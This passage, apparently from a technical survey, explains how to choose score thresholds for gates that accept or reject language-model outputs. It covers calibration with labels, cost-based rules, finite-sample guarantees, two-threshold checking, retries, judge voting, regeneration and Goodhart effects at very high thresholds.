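Collecting 1,000 bad outputs takes about 3,300 labels if 30% of outputs are bad. Even a few labelling mistakes can shift the threshold, because a good output mislabelled as bad will tend to score high and land among the ten highest-scoring outputs labelled bad. Those ten should be reread before the threshold is trusted.

*Steer-to-Detect* (2026) applies the method to a detector of machine-written text, with a target of wrongly flagging 1% of human texts. On four test sets, each with text from a different language model, the actual rate was between 0.80% and 1.30%, which is about as close to the target as a sample of ordinary size allows.

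The precision of acceptance still varies with how often the generator is right.

### Passing a fixed share

An operator whose reviewers can read 300 outputs a day may want to send them the 300 with the lowest scores. The operator can set this threshold by sorting recent scores, without any labels. Meta set its risk cut-offs for code changes this way, first at the safest 25% and later at the safest 50%.

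Setting the threshold at a percentile of scores controls only the share of outputs the gate releases. If the generator starts failing twice as often and the operator recomputes the percentile, the gate releases the same share as before, but more of those outputs are bad. If the operator keeps the old threshold, the gate will probably release a smaller share and send more outputs to reviewers.

Labels can show what a review budget buys. Garland and Berger (2026), in *ROC Analysis for Evaluating Translation Quality Estimation Systems*, describe how to do this for machine translation, where a scorer picks out the segments that people should check. They sort a labelled sample by score and count the errors that remain on the unreviewed side of each possible threshold. In their ten-segment illustration, six segments contain an error:

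- Reviewing the six segments with the worst scores leaves three errors, or 30 per 100 segments.
- Leaving at most 10 errors per 100 segments requires reviewing eight of the ten.
- Reviewing exactly five is impossible, because three segments share a score of 95.

The calculation assumes reviewers fix every error in the segments they read, though an operator who knows how many errors they miss can adjust for this. The sample should also match the real work in language pair, domain, content type and translation system. Garland and Berger suggest a minimum of very roughly 50 segments with errors and 50 without.

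*Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (2026) sets a threshold for a batch of documents whose scores are distributed differently from those in the labelled sample. It uses the sample to estimate an error rate for each range of scores, then multiplies each rate by the number of documents in the batch that fall in that range. It then picks the threshold that sends the fewest documents to an expensive, reliable labeller while meeting an accuracy target. This corrects for a batch with more low scores, but not for one where documents scoring 0.8, for example, have a different error rate than they did in the sample.

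### Testing thresholds on users

In an A/B test, the system randomly assigns users to one of two thresholds, and the operator compares how the two groups behave. Atlassian chose the threshold for its code review comments this way. The test needs no labels and can directly measure results the operator cares about, but it assumes that users' behaviour reveals the quality of the outputs.

A test can detect users' annoyance at a bad comment, but users can't react to a good comment that the gate withheld, so the test misses that loss unless it also tracks later results, such as bugs. Talukder and Haque describe the same asymmetry in their assistant, where a false alarm interrupts the conversation but a miss leaves the user no worse off than without the assistant. Clicks also can't reveal that an answer is wrong if users believe it.

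The choice of metric can determine which threshold a test favours. Suppose that, in the 1,000-output example, a stricter threshold passes 50% of the good outputs and 5% of the bad ones. The gate then releases 350 good outputs and 15 bad ones, so the share of released outputs that are good rises from 91.3% to 95.9%. A test that measures the share of outputs users find useful will favour the stricter threshold, while a test that counts useful outputs will favour the looser one, which delivers 280 more of them.

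A/B tests also need a lot of traffic. Suppose engineers act on 60% of comments with the looser threshold and 62% with the stricter one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, a test needs more than 9,000 comments at each threshold, about four times the 2,256 findings in DoorDash's evaluation.

### Weighing explicit costs

If the operator can say how bad each mistake is, the threshold follows from arithmetic. Let $C_{FA}$ be the cost of a false accept and $C_{FR}$ the cost of a false reject, and let $q$ be the probability that an output is good. Releasing it costs $(1-q)\,C_{FA}$ on average, and withholding it costs $q\,C_{FR}$. Releasing is cheaper when $(1-q)\,C_{FA} < q\,C_{FR}$, which rearranges to

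$$q > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + C_{FR}}.$$

If a false accept is nine times as bad as a false reject, the gate should release outputs that are more than 90% likely to be good. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. Only the ratio matters, so the operator just needs to decide how many good answers they would give up to stop one bad one.

Each cost in the formula is how much more the wrong decision costs than the right one. Suppose releasing a bad output costs \$10, and every rejected output goes to a reviewer for \$1. Rejecting the bad output would cost \$1, so a false accept costs \$9 extra. A false reject costs \$1 extra, so the threshold is 0.9.

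An operator without calibrated probabilities can try each threshold on a labelled set and keep the one with the lowest total loss. In the 1,000-output example, if a false accept counts nine times as much as a false reject, the 60 false accepts and 70 false rejects give a loss of 60 × 9 + 70 = 610. Releasing everything would give a loss of 2,700 and withholding everything 700, so the gate is only slightly better than having no product. On the harder requests, where only 400 outputs in 1,000 are good, the same threshold gives a loss of 1,120, while withholding everything gives 400. The operator should then set a much higher threshold for those requests or switch the system off for them.

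The same rule has a geometric form. Garland and Berger treat an error as the positive case, so their ROC curve plots the share of faulty segments that the scorer flags against the share of clean segments that it flags. Each threshold is a point on the curve. Points with equal total cost lie on a straight line whose slope is

$$\frac{C_{FR}}{C_{FA}} \times \frac{\text{number of clean segments}}{\text{number of faulty segments}}.$$

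In one example, one segment in six contains an error, and a missed error is considered ten times as bad as a false alarm. There are five correct segments for each one with an error, so the operator draws a line with a slope of 1/10 × 5 = 0.5. The operator then slides the line towards the upper left corner until it only just touches the ROC curve. That point gives the best threshold.

Suppose 100 of 600 segments are faulty and, near the threshold, flagging another 1% of the clean segments also catches another 0.5% of the faulty ones. This adds five false alarms and catches half an error, which cancel out if a missed error counts ten times as much as a false alarm. At the threshold score there are therefore ten clean segments for every faulty one, so a segment with that score is good with probability 10/11, or about 0.91. The probability rule gives the same number.

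Researchers often choose the threshold that maximizes the Youden index, which is the share of faulty outputs caught minus the share of good outputs wrongly flagged. This selects the point where the ROC curve has a slope of 1. If one output in six is faulty, that choice treats a missed error as five times as bad as a false alarm, which few people who use the index intend.

Garland and Berger call the method a first-order approximation because some missed errors are much more serious than others. An operator who can tell which requests are dangerous could use a higher threshold for them.

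### Guarantees from a finite sample

The thresholds so far performed well on some sample, but part of that may be luck. An operator who has promised that at most 1% of released outputs will be bad needs a safety margin to allow for that. The operator has to control the error rate among released outputs, which is one minus the precision of acceptance. Its other names include selective risk and false discovery rate. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) notes that it equals the marginal false discovery rate when a system gives one answer per question.

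If the operator fixed the threshold before looking at the labels, the Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper bound on the true error rate among accepted examples. When the gate accepts $m$ calibration examples, of which $w$ are bad, the 95% upper bound is the largest true error rate at which the probability of seeing $w$ or fewer bad examples is at least 5%. For example, if the true error rate were 1%, the chance of no errors in 300 accepted examples would be $0.99^{300}$, or 4.9%, so the upper bound after seeing no errors in 300 is about 1%. With three errors in 300, an observed rate of 1%, the upper bound is 2.6%.

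No method can give this guarantee from a handful of labels. Even with no errors, certifying an error rate of at most $\alpha$ with confidence $1-\delta$ takes $\log\delta / \log(1-\alpha)$ accepted examples, as Messoudi and Mansar point out. That is 299 for the 1% target at 95% confidence, and 45 for a 5% target at 90%. Rejected examples don't count, so a gate with 69% coverage needs about 435 labels to get 300 accepted examples. Hoeffding's inequality is easier to compute but gives a looser bound: with no errors in 300 accepted examples, it only certifies an error rate of at most 7.1% at 95% confidence.

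Wang, Duan and colleagues, in *COIN*, use such bounds to choose the threshold for a question-answering system. Their scorer measures the model's uncertainty, so the gate releases answers with low scores. The method has three steps:

1. For a candidate threshold, count the accepted calibration answers and the wrong ones among them.
2. Compute the upper bound on the true error rate from these two counts.
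3. Move from strict thresholds to looser ones, and keep the loosest for which the bound stays within the target.

The 95% confidence in the third step applies only to a single threshold chosen in advance. Suppose an operator tries 20 thresholds that are all slightly too loose. Each has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so if the tests were independent, the chance that at least one passes could be as high as 64%. In practice, the tests use mostly the same accepted examples, which lowers this figure, but it can still be well above 5%.

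*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the search for a threshold as a multiple-testing problem. It tests, for each threshold, the hypothesis that the error rate exceeds the target, and the threshold qualifies only if the test rejects it. The paper offers two main ways to keep the total risk of wrongly qualifying any threshold at $\delta$.

The Bonferroni correction divides $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each must pass at the 0.25% level instead of 5%, and the number of accepted examples needed to meet a 1% error target, if none are wrong, rises from 299 to 597. With 1,000 thresholds, it rises only to 986.

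Fixed-sequence testing needs no correction for multiple tests. The operator lists the thresholds in advance, usually from strict to loose, tests them in that order and stops at the first failure. The procedure can select an unsafe threshold only if the test wrongly accepts the first unsafe one on the list as safe, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$.

Wang, Duan and colleagues say that COIN needs no Bonferroni correction because the error rate tends to rise as the gate loosens. Their formal rule also requires every stricter threshold to pass, and this requirement is what makes the correction unnecessary, as in fixed-sequence testing. A programmer who instead takes the loosest passing threshold, even if a stricter one fails, loses that protection. Followed literally, though, the formal rule could never select a threshold, because the strictest ones accept too few answers to pass. Meeting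 a 15% target at 95% confidence takes 19 accepted answers even with no errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this problem in their image-classification test by dropping thresholds that accept fewer than 25 examples.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, show that this kind of search can fail. They examine LEC, a related method that scans all thresholds and picks the loosest one that looks safe on the calibration data. LEC is designed to meet the target only on average over calibration sets, and they construct an exact example in which it misses even that. As the gate loosens, each wrong answer it admits counts against the threshold and each correct answer counts in its favour, so a lucky run of correct answers can make an unsafe threshold look safe again. Their fix starts from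 a threshold shown to be safe on separate data and searches only a limited distance beyond it. It is conservative when the starting threshold has little margin.

If testing stops at the first failure, one unlucky result early in the list prevents any good threshold after it from being certified. For language-model answers, *I-CALM* (2026) compromises by starting the search from several preset points and dividing $\delta$ among them. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026), which studies a system that silences false alarms in intensive care, uses Bonferroni because it doesn't depend on the order of the tests. The paper also distinguishes two reasons for finding no certified threshold. The model isn't good enough if the observed error exceeds the target. If only the upper bound exceeds it, more labels may help.

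Messoudi and Mansar compared three ways of choosing a threshold in 282 settings, which pair each of 47 scorer-dataset combinations with six error budgets from 5% to 50%. The table leaves out settings in which a method found no threshold or released nothing on the test set.

| Method | Settings with a measurable error | Over budget on test data | Average excess | Largest excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
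| Read the score as a probability | 250 | 42.0% | 7.1 points | 73.3 points |
| Loosest threshold within budget on the calibration set | 209 | 51.7% | 1.2 points | 8.6 points |
| Learn then Test, 90% confidence | 153 | 7.8% | 0.1 points | 3.5 points |

The second row looks worst, but its overruns are usually small. A threshold that only just meets the budget on one sample will exceed it on about half of new samples. Reading scores as probabilities exceeds the budget less often but can exceed it by a huge amount. Learn then Test stays within budget most reliably, but often because it returns no threshold. At the 5% budget, it certified a threshold for only 10 of the 47 combinations.

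A gate with a guaranteed error limit stays within that limit when it is calibrated on less data, but it becomes stricter. With a 15% target on the TriviaQA dataset, COIN's average test error was 12.6% when half the data went to calibration and 10.2% when a tenth did. The extra strictness would have rejected some correct answers along with the wrong ones.

All of these guarantees assume that future cases are independent draws from the same population as the calibration set. A new generator, a new group of customers or a new kind of request can break this assumption, and the calculation won't show when it does. A system that retries after a rejection also releases a different population of outputs from one that makes a single attempt, so the operator has to calibrate the whole procedure, including the retries. The guarantees also apply only to the average error, so a gate with a true error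 of 1% overall can have an error of 10% on a topic that makes up 5% of its released outputs.

### Two thresholds with checks in between

A gate with a single threshold must accept or reject every output, even when the score is weak evidence of quality. A gate with two thresholds releases outputs that score above the upper one, withholds those that score below the lower one, and sends the rest to an oracle. The oracle is a slower and more reliable check by a person, a stronger model or a test suite.

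The thresholds again follow from the losses. Suppose a false accept has a loss of 10, a false reject a loss of 4 and a check a loss of 1. If $q$ is the probability that an output is correct, releasing it has an expected loss of $10(1-q)$ and withholding it has an expected loss of $4q$. Releasing is therefore best when $q$ is above 0.9, withholding is best when $q$ is below 0.25, and checking is best in between. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) proves that with calibrated scores there is always an optimal policy of this form. How many checks it saves depends on how often the scores are close to 0 or 1. If most of them fall in the middle, nearly every output has to be checked.

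The oracle's answers can also keep the thresholds up to date. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, use an update that Kiyani and colleagues introduced. Whenever a check finds a bad output, the upper threshold $\tau_A$ changes to

$$\tau_A + \frac{\eta}{p}\big(\mathbf{1}[s > \tau_A] - \alpha\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the target false accept rate, $\eta$ is a small step size, $p$ is the probability that the system would check an output with that score, and the bracketed indicator is 1 if the output scored above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Leave $p$ aside for now and take a target of 20%. A bad output above the threshold raises it by $0.8\eta$, and a bad output below lowers it by $0.2\eta$. These moves balance when one bad output in five scores above the threshold, which is the target. A mirror-image rule uses good outputs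 to adjust the lower threshold.

This works only if the labelled bad outputs are representative of all bad outputs. In many live systems, only released outputs get labels, because users can't complain about outputs they never see. In the 1,000-output example, only the 60 bad outputs above the threshold would be labelled. The 240 that the gate stopped would not, so the false accept rate would appear to be 100% instead of 20%. Every update then raises the threshold, until the gate releases almost nothing. The good outputs it withholds go unnoticed because they get no labels either.

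Labels that come only from the middle band cause the opposite error. Every bad output in the band scores below the upper threshold, so it lowers that threshold, and every good output in the band raises the lower one. The band shrinks until the two thresholds meet. The system then no longer checks any outputs, so it can't detect the bad ones it accepts.

The remedy is to check a small random share of the outputs outside the band too and give those checks more weight, which is why the update divides by $p$. If the system checks 5% of the outputs it accepts, it will find about 3 of the 60 false accepts. Each counts 20 times, so the estimated total is about 60. Random checks among the rejected outputs do the same for false rejects. In Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, the system also acts on the result of a random check. In Hajihashemi and Shen's algorithm, the system only learns from the result,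 so an output that scored above the upper threshold goes out even if the check finds it wrong.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with random checks, both error rates stay within their targets plus a margin that shrinks over time. This holds for any sequence of requests, even if future requests don't resemble past ones. But the margin can stay large for a long time. One part of it is $\sqrt{2\log(4/\delta)/(Np)}$, where $N$ is the number of bad outputs so far and $p$ is now the lowest checking probability. With checks on 5% of outputs and 95% confidence, this part alone is 42 percentage points after 1,000 bad outputs and 4 points after 100,000.

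In experiments, the two-threshold method saved many checks when the scores were informative. On small Sudoku puzzles, it solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks per puzzle, while checking every step solved 44.2% with 5.32 checks and the scorer alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest competition mathematics problems, where the scores were less decisive, 2 checks per problem gave 60% accuracy, compared with 63.5% for 2.8 checks.

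Hajihashemi and Shen extend the method to several scorers and learn which one to use as the requests change. They tested it with two small, older Qwen models as scorers, on streams that moved from easy problems to hard ones, with a 20% target for both error rates. On all four datasets, the false accept rate stayed between 14% and 20% and the false reject rate between 11% and 20%, with checks on 15% to 25% of the answers. The version with a single scorer exceeded the false accept target every time, with rates from 26% to 84%. Those rates don't contradict the guarantee, because the streams had at most a few thousand answers and the guarantee's margin was still wide at that length. On two of the datasets the oracle was itself a language model, GPT-4o, so a false accept there means only that the method accepted an answer GPT-4o marked wrong.

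Both algorithms control the false accept rate, while COIN and Learn then Test, as described here, control the share of released outputs that are bad.

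## What happens when the system retries until something passes

A system that retries after every rejection can bring coverage close to 100%, however strict its gate is, but it also gives bad outputs more chances to pass.

### The success formula and its ceiling

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, works out how often such a system ends up releasing a good output. Let $p$ be the probability that one sample is good, $t$ the share of good samples that pass the gate, and $f$ the share of bad samples that pass (the false accept rate). One attempt produces a good output that passes with probability $a = tp$. It produces any output that passes with probability $s = a + f(1-p)$. (Here $s$ is a probability, not a score.)

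The system releases the first output that passes. For attempt $j$ to supply a good one, the first $j-1$ attempts must all fail the gate, which has probability $(1-s)^{j-1}$, and attempt $j$ must be good and pass, which has probability $a$. Adding this up over $N$ attempts gives the chance of success:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N} (1-s)^{j-1}a = \frac{a}{s}\Big(1-(1-s)^N\Big).$$

The term in brackets is the chance that at least one output passes within $N$ attempts, and the fraction $a/s$ is the precision of acceptance for that request. More attempts bring the bracketed term closer to 1 but don't change the fraction, so the chance of success cannot exceed $a/s$. The formula also holds for a system that generates all $N$ outputs at once and releases one of the passing outputs at random.

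Suppose a gate passes 90% of good samples and 10% of bad ones. The table compares a request where 30% of samples are good with a hard one where only 2% are.

| Attempts allowed | 30% good: good released | bad released | nothing | 2% good: good released | bad released | nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 7% | 66% | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| 4 | 64% | 17% | 19% | 6% | 33% | 61% |
| 10 | 78% | 20% | 2% | 11% | 60% | 29% |
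| No limit | 79% | 21% | 0% | 16% | 84% | 0% |

On the easier request, retries work well until they approach the 79% ceiling. On the hard request, the ceiling is 16%, and retries add more than five bad outputs for every good one. An operator who watches only coverage would see it rise from 12% to 71% with ten attempts, although most of the new answers are wrong.

*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) likewise states that raising the cap on attempts increases correct and wrong answers in the same proportion, so the reliability of the returned answers doesn't change. Hard requests also use more compute. Without a cap, the average number of attempts is $1/s$, which is 2.9 for the easier request and 8.6 for the hard one.

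The ceiling matters more for an agent that gates each step of a long task. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that if each accepted step is wrong with probability $q$, a chain of $n$ steps contains an error with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. If $q$ is 21%, as for the easier request, a five-step chain contains an error 68% of the time, no matter how many retries each step gets.

The formula assumes that attempts at the same request are independent. But generators often repeat themselves, and a scorer that has rejected an answer will usually reject a near-copy, so real retries may achieve less than the formula predicts. Iyengar notes that the formula doesn't model duplicated answers.

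A generator that revises its answer using the scorer's feedback can also find the scorer's weak points, so that $f$ rises from one attempt to the next. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (2026) warns that a scorer that is reliable on isolated outputs can accumulate false accepts this way. It proposes a stopping rule that keeps the expected share of accepted outputs that are bad below a chosen level, even when the generator adapts.

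### Why the later attempts are worse

Precision of acceptance is the same at every attempt for a single request, but across a mixture of requests it falls with each further attempt, because the easy requests pass early and the hard ones remain.

Suppose half of all requests are like the easier one in the table and half are like the hard one. An output that passes on the first attempt is then good 63% of the time, but one that passes on the tenth is good only 27%. An operator could check for this decline in production logs by labelling a few accepted outputs from early and late attempts.

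Real workloads do mix easy and hard problems. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct's attempts at a set of 128 competition problems are correct 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, at least one of ten attempts would be correct 96% of the time. The measured figure is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems.

The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a bad output does. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), using HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They used the exercises' own unit tests as gates, not learned scorers, and checked whether programs were correct with a larger set of hidden tests. A correct program earned 1 point, accepting an incorrect one lost between 0 and 8 points, and giving up scored zero.

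With a penalty of 4 points for each false accept, the best cap was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though they treated compute as free. When the penalty was high enough, the best cap was zero, so it was better not to use the model at all. They attributed the effect to the mix of tasks, many of which were very easy and many very hard. The effect also varied by model. False accepts grew slowly with more attempts for the Code Llama models, so their best cap was much higher when the penalty was small.

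The half-and-half mixture above behaves similarly. If a bad answer does as much harm as a good answer does good, the best cap is four attempts. On the fifth, the harm from new false accepts on the hard requests outweighs the gain from new good answers on the easier ones. If all requests were equally hard, every attempt would offer the same odds, so the operator should either retry as long as compute allows or not start.

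Stroebl and colleagues also concluded that a weak model can't catch up with a strong one by retrying, however many attempts it gets, if its accepted outputs are right less often than the strong model's first attempts. Several models in their tests fell below GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy for this reason.

Their models are two years old, but the problem persists, at least for small models. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) also used visible tests as the gate and further tests to check whether the programs were correct. Of the programs that passed the gate, 25 of 69 from one model and 11 of 62 from another were wrong. None of the 95 rejected programs was right. The paper points out that the system never retries a wrong first answer that passes. In the table's easier case, 7% of requests produce such an answer, so even a perfect method of repairing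 rejected outputs couldn't raise success above 93%.

Stopping at the first pass saves compute, and a system can use the saved compute on requests that haven't passed yet. In Iyengar's simulations on competitive programming problems, this raised success by 0.56 percentage points over a fixed plan with the same total budget. Iyengar notes that wrong programs rarely passed the visible tests in these simulations. With a more permissive gate, this policy would move compute to the requests where retries mostly produce false accepts.

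### How strict the gate should be

A gate can make a system worse if the system gets only one attempt. Iyengar tested this on a coding agent's recorded attempts at 492 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues in which hidden tests determine whether a code change resolves the issue. A language model scored each change by estimating the probability that it was correct. With one attempt per issue, rejecting changes that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%.

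With one attempt, the gate could not have raised the success rate, because a withheld change counts as a failure here. Success is $tp$, which can't exceed the ungated rate $p$. The size of the drop shows that the scorer rejected about 23% of the correct changes. The measure leaves out the benefit of stopping wrong changes, which could justify the loss in a product where a wrong change does real harm.

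A false reject does less damage when the system is allowed more attempts, because a later attempt may replace the lost output. Iyengar's method uses a small labelled sample to choose a threshold for each maximum number of attempts. It chose no gate for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. Averaged over maximums from 1 to 16, it scored within 0.33 points of the best choice in hindsight, compared with losses of 2.62 points for a fixed threshold of 0.5 and 3.58 for no gate.

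The success formula explains the pattern. With few attempts, the main risk is that nothing passes, which favours a lenient gate. As the number of attempts grows, something almost always passes, so only the ceiling matters. The looser gate from the A/B-test example passes 90% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones, and the stricter gate passes 50% of good outputs and 5% of bad ones. Here both are applied to requests on which 30% of samples are good.

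| Attempts allowed | Success with no gate | Looser gate | Stricter gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 15% |
| 2 | 30% | 43% | 27% |
| 4 | 30% | 58% | 45% |
| 8 | 30% | 65% | 65% |
| 16 | 30% | 66% | 78% |

An operator who changes the retry limit should therefore reconsider the threshold too. Rho and Lee also raise their thresholds as the number of samples grows, but they do this to keep false accepts on hard prompts constant.

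The choice of threshold also depends on how the scorer's errors vary between requests. On SWE-bench, the scorer was more lenient on easy issues. One version of Iyengar's method assumed that correct changes passed at the same rate on every issue. It picked the wrong threshold at 16 attempts, and its average loss was 2.36 points, almost as much as always using a threshold of 0.5.

### When more judges help

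Another way to use extra compute is to score each output several times and take a majority vote. More votes would reduce both false accepts and false rejects if judges were right more often than not and their mistakes were independent. In practice, the same wrong answer tends to fool many judges, and a majority vote makes such an answer more likely to pass.

Suppose 60% of wrong answers are each accepted by three judges in four, and the other 40% by only one in twenty. A single random judge accepts 47% of wrong answers. A large panel that decides by majority vote accepts 60%, because most judges are wrong about every answer in the first group. In Iyengar's version of this example, 40% of samples are good and both methods accept 90% of the good ones, so switching from a single judge to a panel lowers the ceiling on success from 56% to 50%.

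The exact condition compares two ratios. Let $T_k$ and $F_k$ be the shares of good and bad outputs that pass a majority vote of $k$ judge calls. On a given request, $k$ calls give a lower ceiling than one call exactly when

$$\frac{F_k}{F_1} > \frac{T_k}{T_1}.$$

A higher false accept rate alone isn't enough to lower the ceiling, since the vote may rescue good outputs at an even greater rate.

Iyengar tested this with eight LLM judges, treating each call as going to one of them at random. On the competition problems of MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the pass rate of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.052. The pass rate of correct answers rose from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of only 1.026. A third of the wrong answers passed at least six of the eight judges.

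Making nine judge calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the MATH-500 problems, but only slightly. The average ceiling stayed at about 72%, and measured success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points. The larger loss came from the extra compute: when each judge call took as much compute as generating an answer, always making nine calls did 1.69 points worse than the best use of the same budget.

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the vote helped: it multiplied the pass rate of wrong answers by 0.75 and that of correct answers by 1.07. The average ceiling rose from 56.9% to 63.8%, and success rose by 1.2 points with 4 samples and by 4.8 points with 64. Because the same panel of judges helped on one dataset and was useless on another, an operator needs labelled outputs from their own task to know whether to pay for more judges.

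### When regeneration helps

A retry can also replace a good answer with a bad one. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector flagged 540 of a model's 1,319 answers, and the system replaced every flagged answer with a second attempt. The detector was accurate, since 473 of the flagged answers were wrong and only 67 were right. But the second attempts fixed 58 of the wrong answers and replaced 50 of the right ones with wrong ones, for a net gain of 8 correct answers.

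If $R$ is the share of flagged wrong answers that a retry fixes and $D$ is the share of flagged right answers that it spoils, retries help only when more than $D/(R+D)$ of the flagged answers are wrong. Here $R$ was 12.3% and $D$ was 74.6%, so the break-even point was 86%. Of the answers the detector flagged, 88% were wrong, just above that point. When the generator is weak, blindly replacing flagged answers is worthwhile only if the gate is very precise.

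The system can avoid much of this damage by also scoring the new output and keeping the old one unless the new one scores higher. *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to diffusion language models, which fill in masked positions of a text instead of writing it word by word from left to right. The scorer adds a small trained component to the generator's own network. It learned to predict success from a partly written solution by training on the generator's past attempts, labelled by whether the final answer was correct.

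The system scores the solution after every block of 32 tokens (short pieces of text). If the score is below 0.5, it generates four alternatives for that block and keeps the highest-scoring version, which may be the original. It does this at most three times per problem.

Across five mathematics and programming benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model from 35.3% to 43.4%, using 1.9 to 3.5 times the compute of a single attempt. The gain depended on the quality of the score. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the same procedure raised accuracy from 68.7% to 78.8% with the trained scorer, but only to 72.2% with the generator's own token probabilities as the score. When the generator was asked whether its partial solution was correct, accuracy fell to 67.9%.

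Most of the benefit of regeneration came from blocks with low scores. Oh and colleagues took 436 partial solutions and compared continuing from the latest block against regenerating it. When the block scored below 0.1, regeneration raised the eventual success rate from 13.9% to 26.1%. When it scored at least 0.9, regeneration raised the rate only from 92.4% to 93.4%.

This procedure always returns an answer, so its threshold determines only where it uses compute. The exact value therefore matters much less than it does for a gate that withholds outputs. On GSM8K, accuracy stayed between 77.5% and 79.2% for every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, while compute rose from 1.79 to 2.61 times that of a single attempt. When the scorer wrongly flagged a solution, the procedure usually kept the original. In the main GSM8K run, regeneration fixed 154 wrong answers and broke 20 right ones.

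### What very high thresholds select for

If retries take little compute, an operator could set a very high threshold and retry until the system produces an outstanding output. Whether this works depends on the scorer's rarest and largest errors.

The score is $V + \varepsilon$, where $V$ is the output's true quality and $\varepsilon$ is the scorer's error. An output can pass a high threshold because it is very good, because the scorer greatly overrates it, or because of a combination of the two. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa (2023) analysed which of these dominates when the error is independent of the quality. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

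The answer depends on the tails of the two distributions, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare:

- If the error is light-tailed, with extreme values becoming rare faster than exponentially, then raising the threshold $\tau$ keeps improving the outputs. The average quality of what passes, $\mathbb{E}[V \mid V+\varepsilon \ge \tau]$, grows without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit. Normally distributed errors meet this condition.
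- If the error is heavy-tailed, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of quality, the average quality of what passes eventually falls back to $\mathbb{E}[V]$, the average of all outputs. The gate then does no better than releasing an output at random.

When the score's errors have light tails, a huge error is so improbable that a high score most likely comes from good quality combined with a moderate error. If the tails are heavy, it most likely comes from a single huge error.

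A numerical example shows how abrupt the change can be. Suppose quality and ordinary scoring error are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but one output in 10,000 has a quirk that gets it an enormous score whatever its quality. At a threshold of 3, about one output in 60 passes, and only 0.6% of passing outputs have the quirk. Passing outputs have an average quality 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. At a threshold of 6, about one output in 9,000 passes, and 90% of passing outputs have the quirk. Passing outputs then have an average quality only 0.3 standard deviations above the mean.

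The result matters for systems that make thousands of attempts. An ordinary gate that passes a tenth of outputs is far from this region. Capping the score at 1 doesn't remove the danger, which depends on whether the outputs with the very highest scores are mostly good. A quirk can push an output's score to 0.999, just as it can push it to 50 on an unbounded scale.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models. One model's scores on 16,000 texts written by a language model were close to normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed error. On random strings of tokens, the results were similar for the other model and ambiguous for the first. This is mildly reassuring, but both models are small and old by now, and a sample of 16,000 would probably miss a quirk that affects one output in a million.

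The independence assumption is the weakest part of the argument. Kwa and colleagues say it seems to be false in practice, and a critic of the original post objected that a highly manipulative text breaks the ordinary relation between rating and quality altogether, unlike random noise. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves that selecting for high scores is never worse than choosing at random if independence holds. When it fails, selection can be worse than random even if the scorer is right on average at every level of quality.

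Light-tailed errors aren't enough either if they aren't independent of output quality. In one counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, the scorer is exact for very good and very bad outputs but makes normally distributed errors, with a standard deviation of 2, on outputs of middling quality. Excellent outputs are rarer than middling ones with a large error in their favor. As the threshold rises, the gate therefore accepts mostly middling outputs, and the average quality of what it accepts falls to that of a random draw. Making the scorer more accurate on the best outputs has made the gate worse, because errors no longer raise their scores too.

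### The first acceptable output or the best-scoring one

A system with a budget of $N$ samples could skip the threshold and release the output with the highest score. In Iyengar's analysis, as $N$ grows, the probability that this output is good approaches the share of good outputs at the top of the score range. If the system instead releases the first output that passes the threshold, its success rate is at most $a/s$, the share of good outputs among all those above the threshold. Choosing the top score is therefore better when the highest scores are the most reliable, and worse when most of them result from a quirk.

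When scores have no such quirk, a gate can make better use of the same compute than picking the best of a fixed number of samples. In the normal example without the quirk, the best-scoring of 16 samples has an average quality of 1.25. A gate that passes one output in 16 also uses 16 samples on average, but its outputs have an average quality of 1.39. The gate stops as soon as an output passes, which leaves more samples for requests whose early outputs fail. This advantage requires a threshold that suits each request and no cap on attempts. On a harder request, the same threshold could take hundreds of attempts.

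On SWE-bench, submitting the highest-scoring attempt did better than every threshold Iyengar tried when there were two or more attempts. With 16 attempts, it beat the best of three fixed thresholds by 4.4 points. The comparison somewhat favours this method, because it always submits something and the benchmark scores a withheld change no higher than a wrong one.

The result doesn't hold everywhere. Choosing the answer with the highest combined score from many reward models and judges reached 86% to 93% on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for judges that accept or reject. On GPQA, it reached about 43%, below the 46% to 49% from a single judge call. These comparisons change both the scorer and the selection rule, so they can't show how much each contributed.

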